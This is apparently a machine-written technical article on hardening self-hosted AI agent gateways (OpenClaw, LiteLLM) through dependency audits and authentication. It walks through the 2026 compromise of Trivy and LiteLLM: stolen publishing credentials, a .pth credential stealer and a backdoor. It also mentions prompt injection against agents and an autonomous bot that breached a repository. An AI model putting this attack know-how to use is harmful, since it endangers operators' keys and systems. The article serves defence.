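# Security hardening of AI agent software: dependency auditing and gateway authentication

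## What an agent gateway and its dependencies expose

An AI agent framework is software that lets a language model call tools, run commands and keep state on a user's behalf. People who run one on their own computer or server take on two security problems that have little to do with the model. The framework depends on many third-party packages, any of which may contain a flaw or code that an attacker planted. It also usually includes a gateway, a long-running network service through which clients, devices or applications reach the agent, or the models and tools behind it. Anyone who can send commands to the gateway can do most of what the agent can do. Dependency auditing checks the installed packages against published records of known problems. Gateway authentication makes callers prove who they are before the gateway acts for them.

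The main examples are two open-source programs, OpenClaw and LiteLLM. OpenClaw is a personal assistant that people host themselves. It gained more than 100,000 GitHub stars in five days, according to *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026), a report by Oasis Security, which found a serious flaw in it. LiteLLM is a language-model gateway that organisations mostly run on servers. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that it is present in about a third of cloud environments, based on customer data from the cloud security company Wiz.

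### One message through OpenClaw

Suppose a user opens OpenClaw's web interface and asks the agent to find last month's invoices on the laptop and send them to an accountant. The interface must first connect to the gateway, which OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* describes as a single long-lived process on the host. It uses a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so that both ends can send messages at any time. By default, the gateway listens on port 18789 at 127.0.0.1, the loopback address, which only programs on the same machine can connect to directly. The operating system uses the port number to direct incoming traffic to the right program. The client's first message must be a connection request, which in the usual set-up includes a token or password. If the first message is anything else, the gateway closes the connection.

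The client then sends the user's text. The gateway immediately returns a run number and does the work in the background. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* describes the steps. The gateway finds the session the message belongs to, loads the agent's workspace files and skills (folders of instructions for particular tasks), assembles them into a prompt, and sends it to the model provider. The model replies with either text or a tool call. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains that a tool call is only structured output that names a tool and its parameters. OpenClaw's own code, not the model, executes the call on the machine and returns the result to the model, which may then make another call. In the invoice example, one call might search a folder and the next might send an email. When the model has no more calls to make, the gateway streams the answer to the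 client and saves the transcript. A run can last up to 48 hours under the default settings.

The tools can also act on devices other than the laptop. A phone or a second computer can join the gateway as a "node" and let it run commands such as taking a picture, recording the screen or reading the device's location. Once the user has paired a Mac as a node, the gateway can run shell commands on it, which OpenClaw's *Security* calls remote code execution. The gateway also keeps the logged-in sessions with WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and other chat services, so the invoice request could have come in as a chat message, without any client connecting to port 18789.

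By default, OpenClaw runs commands on the gateway host or a node without asking the user for approval. Its *Security trust model* presents this as a deliberate choice for a machine with one trusted operator. The sandbox that would confine the tools is optional. This design is convenient, but it makes who counts as the operator an important question.

### A gateway that holds the model keys

LiteLLM's gateway sits between an organisation's applications and model providers. According to its documentation, it offers one endpoint, in OpenAI's API format, for more than 100 providers. The operator sets a master key, which carries administrator rights, and uses it to issue virtual keys to applications. Each virtual key has its own permitted models, budget and rate limits, according to LiteLLM's *Virtual Keys*. The provider keys, which anyone who obtains them can use to spend money, stay in the gateway's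 configuration or database.

LiteLLM's *Life of a Request* describes the steps a request goes through. An application sends its prompt and a virtual key to the gateway on port 4000. The gateway looks up the key, first in a cache and then in its database, and checks the budget and rate limits. A router picks one of the available copies of the requested model and can try another if that copy fails. LiteLLM translates the request into the provider's format, makes the call and returns the answer in OpenAI's format. It records the cost afterwards so that database writes don't delay the reply.

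The same gateway can also forward tool calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. An agent can use LiteLLM to reach both its model and its tools, which gives the gateway access to everything the agent reads or does through it.

LiteLLM is also a Python library that a developer can import into a single application without running a server. A machine may therefore have the LiteLLM package installed even though nobody runs a gateway on it, and its owner may not know the package is there.

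### How many packages come along

A package is a bundle of code published under a name and a version number. Installers fetch packages from public stores called registries. OpenClaw belongs to the JavaScript ecosystem, whose registry is npm, and LiteLLM uses Python, whose registry is PyPI. A direct dependency is a package the developer asked for, while a transitive dependency is one the installer adds because another package needs it, which may itself be three or four steps removed from anything the developer chose.

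A package release can be vulnerable, meaning that a legitimate version has an accidental security flaw, or malicious, meaning that an attacker has put harmful code into it. The two call for different defences. Either may be covered by an advisory, a record that lists the affected versions and the version that fixes the problem. Many advisories carry a CVE number, an identifier from a shared public catalogue that lets vendors, tools and administrators refer to the same flaw. For example, CVE-2026-59822 identifies a fault in how LiteLLM checked callers trying to use its MCP tools.

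*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) gives the best available figure for the scale of these dependencies. Cesarano and Monperrus built a reference stack of 48 open-source projects that covers the whole life of an AI system, from collecting data through training to serving a model. They listed the roles such a system needs to fill, such as a vector store or a model registry, and used a language model to propose candidates for each. They kept a candidate only if a primary source, such as an engineering blog or a system paper, confirmed its use in production. They then fixed each project at a released version and let its own package manager work out the dependencies.

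The 48 projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, or about 97 per project, and these resolve to 11,508 transitive packages. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code. The transitive packages, which operators don't choose, add 309 million, nearly four times as many.

Nobody installs all 48 projects to run an assistant, so one copy of OpenClaw depends on fewer than 11,508 packages, and some of the installed code may never run. The method also undercounts in places. For C and C++ components, Cesarano and Monperrus read the direct dependencies from the build files but did not attempt the transitive ones, and their graph leaves out anything a program loads only while running, such as graphics drivers. The study also counts packages, not flaws. Still, it shows that reviewing the code by hand is hopeless, even for a stack a tenth of the size, and that any workable check has to be automatic.

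Maintainers can reduce the number of dependencies somewhat. LiteLLM now offers a smaller package, litellm-core, with fewer mandatory dependencies, for applications that need only the library, according to its *Getting Started*. But the list of packages can also depend on when the software is installed. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* notes that the main OpenClaw package resolves its dependencies at installation. Plugins add more code, which runs inside the gateway's own process.

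### Addresses, proxies and origins

Binding means choosing the network address on which a service accepts connections. A service bound to loopback accepts direct connections only from programs on the same machine. One bound to 0.0.0.0 listens on all of the machine's IPv4 interfaces, so it can be reached from the office or home network and, if no firewall or router blocks the connection, from the internet. OpenClaw binds to loopback by default, and OpenClaw's *Network* states that any wider binding requires working authentication.

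Many operators put a service behind a reverse proxy, a server that receives outside connections and forwards them to the service, often after adding encryption or a login page. Connections then reach the service from the proxy's address instead of the visitor's. If the proxy runs on the same machine, an outside request can look local, so a gateway that trusts local callers has to determine where each connection originated.

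A browser on the user's machine runs code from whatever page the user visits, so a page from any site can try to open a WebSocket to a gateway on a loopback address. The request's origin lets the gateway distinguish its own web interface from another site's page. An origin is the scheme, host and port of the page that sent the request, for instance https, example.com and 443.

### What an attacker gains

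Any malicious program running under a user's account can already read that user's files. Much of the added risk from an agent host comes from keeping many secrets in one place. OpenClaw keeps its state in one directory, and its documentation advises users to assume that anything there may contain secrets. The directory can hold WhatsApp credentials, logins for model providers, access tokens for connected tools, the gateway's own token, and transcripts containing any passwords, file contents and command output that passed through a conversation. The configuration file may also hold Telegram and Slack tokens. Users can replace plaintext secrets in that file with references to a separate store, but the documentation warns that this does not isolate the process, so an agent with file or shell tools can still read any plaintext copy it can reach.

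An attacker who controls the gateway also has little need for malware, since the agent already has the tools and the accounts. Oasis Security says such an attacker could tell the agent to search the victim's Slack history for keys, read private messages, copy files from connected devices, and run shell commands on any paired node. The company equates this with a full compromise of the workstation. Its demonstration showed only connecting with full permissions and conversing with the agent. The rest is inference, and Oasis sells a product for managing agents' access. The inference still looks sound, because OpenClaw's own threat model describes the agent as having the same powers. An installation with a sandbox and a short list of tools would give an attacker less.

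Sharing a gateway increases the potential damage. In OpenClaw, the shared token or password gives full operator rights, and under the default settings an agent outside the sandbox can read every other agent's sessions on the gateway, including other people's transcripts. The project therefore supports one gateway per person or per team whose members trust one another, and tells everyone else to run separate gateways.

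An intruder who breaks into a LiteLLM gateway can run model calls at the victim's expense, which is known as "LLMjacking". Shriki argues that the danger is greater than this because the gateway can hold the keys for every configured provider, handles every prompt and response, runs Python code on the server and can forward requests to internal addresses, so a break-in often leads to access to the surrounding cloud account. According to LiteLLM's security documentation, the database stores provider keys in encrypted form, while request logs and cached prompts stay in plain text. Encryption protects the keys if someone steals a copy of the database, but not from code running inside the gateway, because the gateway has to decrypt them to use them.

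*Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng et al., 2026), a technical report from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, describes the typical failures in this class of software as mundane mistakes with severe consequences, such as leaving a server without a login or letting a web server hand out a configuration file that contains keys. According to the report, individuals and small teams with limited security expertise often run these services, and often expose them directly to untrusted networks.

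### Installed code and accepted connections

An attacker can get at all this through a malicious package that the operator installs. The package runs with the gateway's keys and permissions, sometimes from the moment of installation. It needs no open port and bypasses the password check. Attackers published malicious releases of LiteLLM in March 2026, and a strong gateway password did not protect machines that installed them.

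An attacker can also get in through a connection that the gateway accepts, without first putting anything on the machine. A service that listens on the wrong address without a password can carry out a stranger's commands even if every package is genuine and up to date and a dependency audit finds no problems.

Some attackers need neither a vulnerable dependency nor unauthorized access to the gateway. According to OpenClaw's documentation, in most failures "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked". Attackers can also put hostile instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads, which is called prompt injection. Authentication doesn't check the content of a permitted sender's messages, and dependency audits don't cover messages. Defending against these attacks therefore requires limits on the agent's tools and on who can message it.

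A flaw in the gateway's own code can be both a dependency vulnerability and an authentication failure. CVE-2026-59822, for example, let a caller with a meaningless token open a tool session on a LiteLLM gateway. An audit can flag the affected release once an advisory exists, and updating the package fixes the flaw. Until the operator updates it, the gateway's protection depends on whether an attacker can reach its port.

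## How a dependency audit finds known vulnerabilities

A dependency audit checks a list of package names and version numbers against a list of known flaws. It doesn't examine the code, so it is fast enough to cover thousands of packages, but its results will be wrong or incomplete if either list is.

### Advisories and version ranges

An advisory has to state the affected versions in a form a program can compare. OSV (Open Source Vulnerabilities), a database run by Google, collects advisories from many sources in one such format. Each record names a package and its registry and gives a range of affected versions, from the one that introduced the flaw up to, but not including, the one that fixed it. Audit tools compare each part of a version number separately, so 1.83.10 is newer than 1.83.7, even though it comes first in alphabetical order.

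An audit can find flaws in the agent framework as well as in the packages it depends on. OSV's *OpenClaw* (2026) covers every release of the openclaw package below 2026.3.23. In those releases, a program on the same machine could use the gateway's Canvas component without authenticating.

The npm registry takes its advisories from the GitHub Advisory Database, whose identifiers begin with GHSA. Python has the Python Packaging Advisory Database, whose identifiers begin with PYSEC. OSV includes both. One flaw may therefore have a CVE number, a GHSA number and a PYSEC number, and each record lists the others as aliases so that tools can recognise duplicates.

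### npm audit

The npm audit command normally starts from the project's lock file, which records the exact version of every package in the dependency tree. According to npm's documentation, a user can run the audit without a lock file, but npm then rebuilds the tree each time, so the results may differ between runs. This matters for OpenClaw because a program installed as a global command doesn't normally have a project lock file.

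npm sends the name and versions of every package in the tree to the registry in a single request. It ignores packages that have no version number. The registry returns the advisories whose ranges match, each with a title, a severity and the vulnerable versions. If the request fails, npm falls back on a slower service that takes the full tree.

npm then works out which other packages the flaw affects. Suppose that foo is vulnerable from 1.0.2 up to, but not including, 2.0.0, and that bar requires foo 1.1.0 or a later 1.x release. Nobody can install this version of bar without a vulnerable foo, so npm flags bar too. It calls this a "meta-vulnerability". A single flaw deep in the tree can therefore put several packages in the report.

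The command npm audit fix installs newer versions where the developer's declared version ranges allow it. npm makes a fix that requires a version outside those ranges only with the --force option, which may bring in a major release that breaks the application. This option also turns off several unrelated safeguards, so it is a poor choice for an unattended build. A dry run shows the proposed changes without making them.

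When the audit ends, it returns an exit code, a number the build system uses to check whether the command succeeded. The code is zero if npm found no known vulnerabilities. By default, any finding produces a nonzero code, which normally stops the build. The audit-level setting changes the lowest severity that counts as a failure, but the report still includes every finding. With the level set to "high", for example, the Canvas flaw, which GitHub rates as moderate, would appear in the log even though the build passed. Few people read the log of a successful build, so a team that uses this setting needs another way to see the remaining alerts.

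npm's omit option can leave development packages, such as test tools, out of the list that npm sends for the audit. npm omits them automatically when an environment variable marks the machine as a production system.

### pip-audit

pip-audit is a separate Python tool, maintained in part by the security company Trail of Bits with support from Google. It can check the packages installed in the current environment, a requirements file or a project's lock file. An installed environment is the simplest case because the versions are already settled.

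If a requirements file leaves versions open, pip-audit has to resolve the dependencies as the installer would, which can take as long as an installation and can run code from the packages. PyPI's *pip-audit* gives this rule: "If you wouldn't pip install it, you should not pip audit it". Users can avoid dependency resolution by fixing every version in the file, preferably with hashes.

By default, pip-audit looks up each package through PyPI, which supplies records from the Python Packaging Advisory Database, but the user can choose OSV instead. The report lists the package, its version, the advisory's identifier and the versions that contain a fix. The report has no severity column and pip-audit has no equivalent of audit-level, so one known vulnerability of any severity produces exit code 1. A user can exclude an advisory by its identifier.

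pip-audit's --fix option upgrades the affected packages. In the project's own example, Flask 0.5 has one flaw fixed in 0.12.3 and another fixed in 1.0. pip-audit installs 1.0, which removes both, because 0.12.3 would still have the second flaw.

### Auditing LiteLLM 1.83.6

The same mistake is easy to make with LiteLLM. Suppose a team has pinned its gateway to version 1.83.6 and runs an audit. The best-known alert is CVE-2026-42208. When the gateway checked a caller's key, it put the supplied value directly into the text of a database query, so a caller without a valid key could read the database and perhaps change it. OSV's *LiteLLM has SQL Injection in Proxy API key verification* (2026) lists 1.81.16 as the version that introduced the flaw and 1.83.7 as the one that fixed it. Version 1.83.6 is therefore affected, and the audit report lists 1.83.7 as the suggested upgrade.

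That upgrade removes the alert but leaves the gateway open to other attacks. The table shows eight of the advisories that cover version 1.83.6. The additional entries come from OSV's records *PYSEC-2026-3477*, *PYSEC-2026-2600*, *PYSEC-2026-3476* and *PYSEC-2026-3479*, OSV's *LiteLLM* (2026), GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Litellm package* and OffSeq's notice on CVE-2026-145672 (2026).

| Flaw | Who can use it | First fixed version |
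|---|---|---|
| Database query built from the caller's key (CVE-2026-42208) | Anyone who can reach the gateway | 1.83.7 |
| File write through an uploaded skill archive | A user with a suitable key | 1.83.7 |
| Users can make themselves administrators | A user who can reach the account-update function | 1.83.10 |
| Reading local files through a connection test | An administrator or similarly privileged caller | 1.83.10 |
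| Users can create keys that exceed their own permissions | An ordinary internal user | 1.83.14 |
| Host-header bypass (CVE-2026-49468) | Anyone who can reach the gateway, under some conditions | 1.84.0 |
| MCP session with a meaningless token (CVE-2026-59822) | Anyone who can reach the gateway | 1.84.0 |
| File read without authentication (CVE-2026-145672) | Anyone who can reach the gateway | 1.103.10 |

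Version 1.83.7 fixes only two of the eight flaws, and three of the remaining six can be exploited without a valid key. LiteLLM's notice about the database flaw recommended 1.83.10, which also does not fix all eight. Version 1.84.0 fixes every flaw that was in the table before 6 December 2026, when the file-read flaw appeared. The file-read flaw is fixed in 1.103.10, 1.104.8, 1.105.6 and 1.106.5. Other recent flaws also need releases newer than 1.84.0. *LiteLLM LiteLLM* (Torres, 2026) lists three that the company VulnCheck reports as exploited, with fixes in releases including 1.88.6 and 1.91.5. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had not listed these three as exploited by 9 December.

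The team should choose a release that fixes every finding and then run the audit again. Picking a high version number is not enough, because LiteLLM's release pipeline published a malicious version 1.107.0 in October 2026.

The CVE identifiers for the Host-header bypass are also easy to confuse. LiteLLM's *Fixed in 1.84.0+* links the bypass to CVE-2026-48710, but MITRE's official record, *CVE-2026-49468*, gives LiteLLM's flaw its own number. CVE-2026-48710 belongs to Starlette, a web framework that LiteLLM's gateway uses, and OSV's *Starlette has missing Host header validation that poisons request.url.path* lists 1.0.1 as the fixed version. An audit can therefore report a separate finding for each package, with different fixed versions. A team that tells pip-audit to ignore CVE-2026-48710 after upgrading LiteLLM may silence a valid alert about Starlette.

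An audit can also misjudge a release when maintainers backport a fix, which means copying it into older release lines. LiteLLM completed its follow-up work on the Host-header problem in 1.84.3, 1.85.2 and 1.86.2, and in a patched build called 1.83.10-stable.patch.3. OSV marks every version below 1.84.0 as affected and does not list the patched build, so a scanner may flag a gateway that already has the fix. The scanner also passes 1.84.0 for this flaw, although that release lacks the follow-up work.

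Records can also be inconsistent. DepScope's copy of the advisory for a LiteLLM code sandbox escape gives the fixed version as 1.83.11 in its text but 1.83.10 in its version range, which is the part an audit tool reads.

The choice of database can affect how soon an alert appears. In OSV, the GitHub advisory for CVE-2026-42208 is dated 24 April 2026 and the corresponding Python record 29 June. If those dates reflect when each record became available, a default pip-audit run would have missed the flaw for 66 days, while a run that used OSV could have found it. Teams that run LiteLLM therefore have a good reason to query OSV as well.

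### What the audit does not cover

A Python package may contain a compiled C library, or files its maintainer copied from another project. The package's version number is a poor guide to the version of that code. pip-audit's documentation warns that its databases are unlikely to connect a flaw in such a library to the Python package that uses it.

Dependency audits can also miss vulnerabilities in a container image, which packages an application with the parts of an operating system it needs. npm audit checks the JavaScript packages and pip-audit the Python packages, but neither checks the system's encryption library or shell. An operator who runs LiteLLM in a container also needs an image scanner that lists the operating system's packages. The scanner will still miss copied source code that has no package record.

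Skills are a larger gap for agents because a user can add one from a marketplace after installing the framework, so the framework's lock file may not list the skill or its dependencies. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, examined all 48,682 skills on ClawHub, the largest public marketplace, as of March 2026. Of these, 21,580 contained executable code, but only 3,188 had a Python requirements file or an npm lock file that the team could scan. Of the npm skills, 69.6% had no lock file.

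The scanner could determine package versions for 3,128 skills, and 49.6% of them depended on a version with a known CVE. In 78.3% of the vulnerable skills, at least one CVE was already public when the author published the skill, so a check at publication would have caught it. For dependencies with a CVE that was public before the skill was published, the CVE had been public for a median of 676 days.

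The 78.3% figure includes versions that the scanner chose when an author had left the version open. It falls to 57.1% if the count includes only versions that authors specified. Five authors also inflated the number of vulnerable entries by copying in dumps of whole Python environments, which supplied 85.8% of the exact vulnerable Python versions. Six months later, authors had upgraded or removed the vulnerable dependency for only 1.7% of the advisories that the team could check again.

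A dependency audit also doesn't check for flaws in a skill's own scripts, which were more dangerous in Li and colleagues' tests. The team reviewed the code and confirmed that in 315 skills, input from the agent could reach a function that runs commands or code. It exploited 21 of the 22 flaws in skills' own code that it reproduced in a sandbox, but none of 14 dependency flaws. Fourteen cases are too few to give a precise rate, but a difference is plausible because a skill's script receives the agent's input directly, whereas a flaw in a library matters only if the script calls the vulnerable function in a way that triggers it.

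Skills may also include instructions for an agent to install software. Li and colleagues estimate that about 910 skills have a risky installation command in their instruction files, while about 40 have one in their installation scripts. If the agent follows such an instruction, it adds code after the audit has finished.

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher rate, with at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of 31,132 skills from two other marketplaces. Liu and colleagues used an automated detector that counted excessive permissions, dependencies without fixed versions and signs of malice as vulnerabilities, whereas Li and colleagues reviewed accidental flaws by hand and confirmed at least one risk in 381 skills, or 0.8% of the marketplace they studied. The lower figure is a better guide to flaws that an attacker might exploit, although Li and colleagues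 regard it as a minimum. A package audit would leave most of the code in both studies unchecked.

An audit cannot find a flaw that nobody has reported, and a reported flaw may take time to reach a database. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, collected 312,868 security discussions from AI projects on Hugging Face and GitHub and found that their number was growing much faster than that of formal CVE reports. They cite earlier research in which disclosure through vulnerability databases took up to 392 days. *Software Supply Chain Smells* (2026) cites a study by Imtiaz and colleagues in which security advisories followed fixes by a median of 17 days.

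In October 2026, LiteLLM (2026) announced a private registry that gives participating organisations fixes for its most serious flaws before the public release and advisory. The company argues that attackers with AI agents can quickly turn a public patch into an attack, which is a fair concern. But until the advisory is published, an audit that relies on public data won't find the flaw, so everyone outside the programme has to rely on limiting who can reach the gateway.

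### False alarms and reachability

The usual complaint about dependency audits is that they report too much, and an audit offers little protection if developers ignore it. *DEPTEX* (2026) describes developers who ignore update requests because there are so many, and cites research in which developers merged only about 32% of automated update requests.

A dependency audit can correctly report a vulnerability in a package even when the application never runs the vulnerable code. For example, CVE-2026-42208 is a flaw in the key check of LiteLLM's gateway. A developer who imports the LiteLLM library but never starts the gateway gets the same alert as an organisation whose gateway is open to the internet.

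Reachability analysis tries to determine whether an application can call the vulnerable function in a dependency. It builds a call graph, a map of which functions call which others, and looks for a path from the application's entry points to that function. If there is no path, the tool lowers the alert's priority or removes it. *CAPE* (2026) applied this to 6,138 CVEs that a scanner had reported in 30 projects and found no path for 43.3% of them. The share was 53.1% for JavaScript and TypeScript projects and 27.4% for Python ones. JavaScript projects install many build tools that the finished application never uses. The share ranged from 0% to 76.1% across individual projects, so the average is a poor guide to any one installation.

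Other measurements support the complaint more strongly. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) tested 12 popular Go projects and reduced 121 reported vulnerabilities to 31. Go was convenient to test because its vulnerability database lists the affected functions in machine-readable form. Most CVE and GitHub advisories do not, so somebody has to identify the function before a tool can look for it. *Software Supply Chain Smells* cites a study of Maven, the main Java package system, in which fewer than 1% of packages had a path to vulnerable code. For npm audit, *SCARVA* (2026) reports that a tool called VulTracer removed 94% of false positives.

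Li and colleagues found that agent input could reach the vulnerable function in only 3.0% of agent skills with a vulnerable dependency. They also found that the skill imported the vulnerable package at run time in only 24% of skill-CVE pairs.

These percentages measure different things. *CAPE* counted alerts, the Maven study counted packages, and Li and colleagues counted skills and considered only input from an agent. Together they support the claim that many alerts, and in some projects most of them, concern code an attacker cannot use, but a team cannot apply these percentages to its own report.

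The first of two objections to using reachability as a filter is that it leaves some false alarms, because a reachable path does not guarantee a successful attack. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can judge these cases, notes that exploitation may also depend on configuration and environment. *SCARVA* gives the example of the database MongoDB, which contains a reachable path to vulnerable compression code that its default configuration never selects.

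More seriously, the analysis can miss a path. A false alarm wastes time, but a wrong "not reachable" verdict leaves a usable flaw in place and gives the team a reason to stop looking. *When Static Reachability Says No* (2026) points out that Python programs make many calls indirectly, through attributes and decorators, which are hard to trace without running the code. The study finds wrong verdicts by running the code and checking whether any function the tool called unreachable runs. This method finds errors only in the code that the test ran, so the true number may be higher.

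Reachability is therefore more useful for deciding what to fix first than for closing alerts. On an agent host, flaws in the gateway's own network code should come first, especially those an attacker can exploit without a valid key. Shriki confirmed that CVE-2026-59822 was exploitable on hundreds of internet-facing LiteLLM gateways, so an alert for it on a public gateway should be taken seriously. A flaw in an unused part of a library can wait for a routine update. If a compatible fixed release exists, installing it may take less work than proving that the old one is safe.

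A team may still accept an alert, but it should record the reason and set a date to review the decision, because a later change to the application can make unused code reachable. pip-audit has no built-in option to ignore flaws that lack a fix, but a team can write that rule itself using the tool's machine-readable output.

### Where to run the audit

A developer can run an audit before adding or updating a package, when choosing a different package or version takes the least work. pip-audit can run as a pre-commit hook, a check that starts automatically when a developer saves a change to the project's history. The hook doesn't guarantee an audit of every change, because a developer can skip it and the audit needs network access.

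The build server should repeat the check for every proposed change and again before a release, when the exit code can stop a vulnerable version from reaching users. The build should audit the lock file it will install from, otherwise the tool may resolve different versions from those in the release. The audit should also include development packages, even if they never reach production, because they run on developers' computers and build servers, which often hold passwords and publishing keys.

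Li and colleagues recommend that skill registries compare exact dependency versions with OSV when an author publishes a skill, and that they require a lock file for npm skills. Based on their sandbox results, they also recommend ranking flaws in a skill's own code above dependency alerts.

After release, the operator should audit what is actually installed. They can run pip-audit in the gateway's Python environment or, for a container, scan the finished image. pip-audit can also produce a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of components and versions, which another tool can check against new advisories without access to the running gateway. The operator needs to add skills, plugins and manually installed programs to this list.

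A clean audit result goes out of date even if nobody changes the gateway. LiteLLM 1.84.0 had a fix for the Host-header bypass in June, but the same code matched a new critical advisory in December. According to its security posts, LiteLLM expects more advisories from a security review by Trail of Bits, with fixes due over three to four weeks. A daily audit would find a new match within a day of the advisory appearing in the chosen database, whereas an audit tied to builds might not run until the next release.

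The priority of an old alert can also change. Corgea, a software security company, reports that CISA added the Starlette flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 2 September 2026, months after the original advisory. A team that had reasonably postponed the update in the summer then had reason to install it immediately. Repeated audits should therefore check previously accepted alerts against new evidence of attacks, and someone must be responsible for acting on the results.

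## Why an audit misses a newly poisoned release

Repeated audits work reasonably well against accidental flaws. A vulnerable release usually does no harm until an attacker finds the flaw and can reach it, so a team that first learns of the flaw from an advisory often still has time to update. A malicious release can do its damage as soon as someone installs or runs it. At that point only the attacker knows about the harmful code, so no database has an advisory for it, and even an audit that works perfectly will report no known problem.

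Malicious packages also need a different remedy from vulnerable ones. Updating a vulnerable package removes the flaw, which is enough if nobody has exploited it, but an update can't recover passwords that a malicious package has already sent to the attacker.

Most malware on PyPI arrives in new packages, often with names that imitate popular ones, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). It reaches only people who install those packages. In the attacks described here, the attackers added malware to packages that were already widely used, so existing users received it as an ordinary update. Such malware can steal publishing keys from developers who install it, which lets the attackers poison more packages.

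### From upload to alert

On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI. The table shows the events from the first upload to the first audit that could have found them. The upload times come from Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026). The advisory's publication time comes from Schaumann's *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (2026), which reproduces the advisory. PyPI gives intervals instead of clock times for the first report and the quarantine, so the table lists both as time elapsed since the first upload.

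| Time (UTC) | Event | What a dependency audit could do |
|---|---|---|
| 10:39 | Attackers upload version 1.82.7 | Nothing, because no advisory exists |
| 10:52 | Attackers upload version 1.82.8 | Nothing |
| About 11:58 | PyPI receives the first report | Nothing |
| About 13:11 | PyPI quarantines LiteLLM, which blocks new downloads | Nothing, even on machines that already have a malicious version |
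| 16:15 | The Python advisory appears | Flag either version wherever it is still installed |
| Next scheduled run | The operator's audit checks the new advisory | Alert the operator |

The advisory appeared 5 hours and 36 minutes after the first upload. Running the audit more often would have shortened only the delay between the advisory and the next audit. A daily audit scheduled for 16:00 would have run a quarter of an hour before the advisory appeared and would not have flagged the release until the next day, more than 29 hours after the first upload.

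Some commercial tools have their own databases and can report a malicious release sooner. Korolevski and Polkovnychenko (2026), in *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, wrote on the day of the attack that a scanner from their employer, JFrog, already detected the release. But even an advisory published at the moment of quarantine would have come two and a half hours too late for the first victims.

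### How the attackers got LiteLLM's publishing credential

The attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, an open-source security scanner from Aqua Security. LiteLLM's build pipeline, the automated steps that test and publish each release, ran Trivy to check for vulnerabilities.

The breach began on 28 February, when an autonomous bot called hackerbot-claw exploited an unsafe workflow in Trivy's GitHub repository and stole an access token, according to StepSecurity (2026). Snyk reports that the bot used OpenClaw to automate its targeting. The Trivy team disclosed the breach on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026) notes that the team did not revoke all the old ones at once. For a few days, the attackers could have used a still-valid token to read the new credentials.

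On 19 March, the attackers published Trivy 0.69.4, which contained code for stealing credentials. It was available for about three hours, according to GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026). They also redirected 76 of the 77 version tags on the GitHub Action that runs Trivy, for about 12 hours.

Korolevski and Polkovnychenko found that LiteLLM's build script installed the newest Trivy release each time it ran, without pinning the version or checking the file's hash. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), adds that all steps of the pipeline shared one environment on the build service CircleCI, and that this environment held long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI. The malicious Trivy release could therefore read those credentials, which it did not need for scanning.

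Snyk dates this theft to 24 March and places it on GitHub's build service. LiteLLM's account of the location is more credible, since the company knows where its own pipeline ran. Snyk's date is also doubtful. Trivy 0.69.4 was available only on 19 March, so the attackers probably held the credential for about five days before using it. Aqua Security (2026) published an account of the Trivy attack on 22 March, so LiteLLM might still have prevented the later attack by replacing every credential that Trivy could read.

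An audit would not have prompted LiteLLM to do this. GitHub published the Trivy entry in its advisory database at 17:53 UTC on 24 March, more than seven hours after the first malicious LiteLLM release. A Python audit would have missed Trivy anyway, because the pipeline installed it as an operating-system package.

### What versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 did

The attackers uploaded both versions directly to PyPI. LiteLLM's GitHub repository had no release matching 1.82.8, as FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) points out.

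PyPI says the malicious code ran on installation, but according to the advisory, it ran when a program imported any part of the package. Snyk's analysis of the files largely resolves the disagreement. In version 1.82.7, the code was in LiteLLM's gateway server module and ran when a program imported the gateway code. Version 1.82.8 added a file called litellm_init.pth. Python processes .pth files whenever it starts, so the code ran even if no program used LiteLLM. The installer pip is itself a Python program, so the next pip command was enough to trigger it. PyPI's description is therefore roughly right for 1.82.8 but not for 1.82.7.

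Reachability analysis is also the wrong test for a malicious release. Because of the startup file, an application could have had its keys stolen even if LiteLLM 1.82.8 was a transitive dependency that it never used.

The malware collected SSH keys (used to log in to other machines), cloud credentials, database passwords, environment variables and cryptocurrency wallets. It encrypted this data and sent it to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own. It also installed a backdoor, disguised as a "System Telemetry Service", that regularly checked a server for more programs to run. If the malware found an access token for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across a group of machines, it read the stored secrets and tried to install the backdoor on every machine in the group.

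Callum McMahon of FutureSearch discovered the attack because the malware had a bug. A plugin that connected his code editor to MCP tools had installed LiteLLM as a transitive dependency. The malicious startup file launched a new Python process, which ran the same file and launched another, until the machine ran out of memory. Without the bug, the attack could have gone unnoticed for longer. *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack* (Willison, 2026) quotes the transcript in which McMahon used Claude to confirm that the malicious version was still on PyPI.

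The attackers also tried to suppress the warning. According to Snyk, they posted 88 comments from 73 hijacked accounts within 102 seconds on the GitHub page where users were discussing the malware. They then used a LiteLLM maintainer's account to close the discussion as "not planned". An operator who relied on that page could have concluded that the report was false.

### How long the exposure lasted and how many downloads it caused

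LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) states that the two versions were available for about 40 minutes. This can't be right, because PyPI received its first report after 1 hour and 19 minutes and quarantined the project after 2 hours and 32 minutes. Snyk gives about three hours, but PyPI's figure is the best available because PyPI carried out the quarantine. A search of old build logs limited to the first 40 minutes would miss almost three quarters of the exposure period. LiteLLM tells users to check any installation made between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC, which is the safer range.

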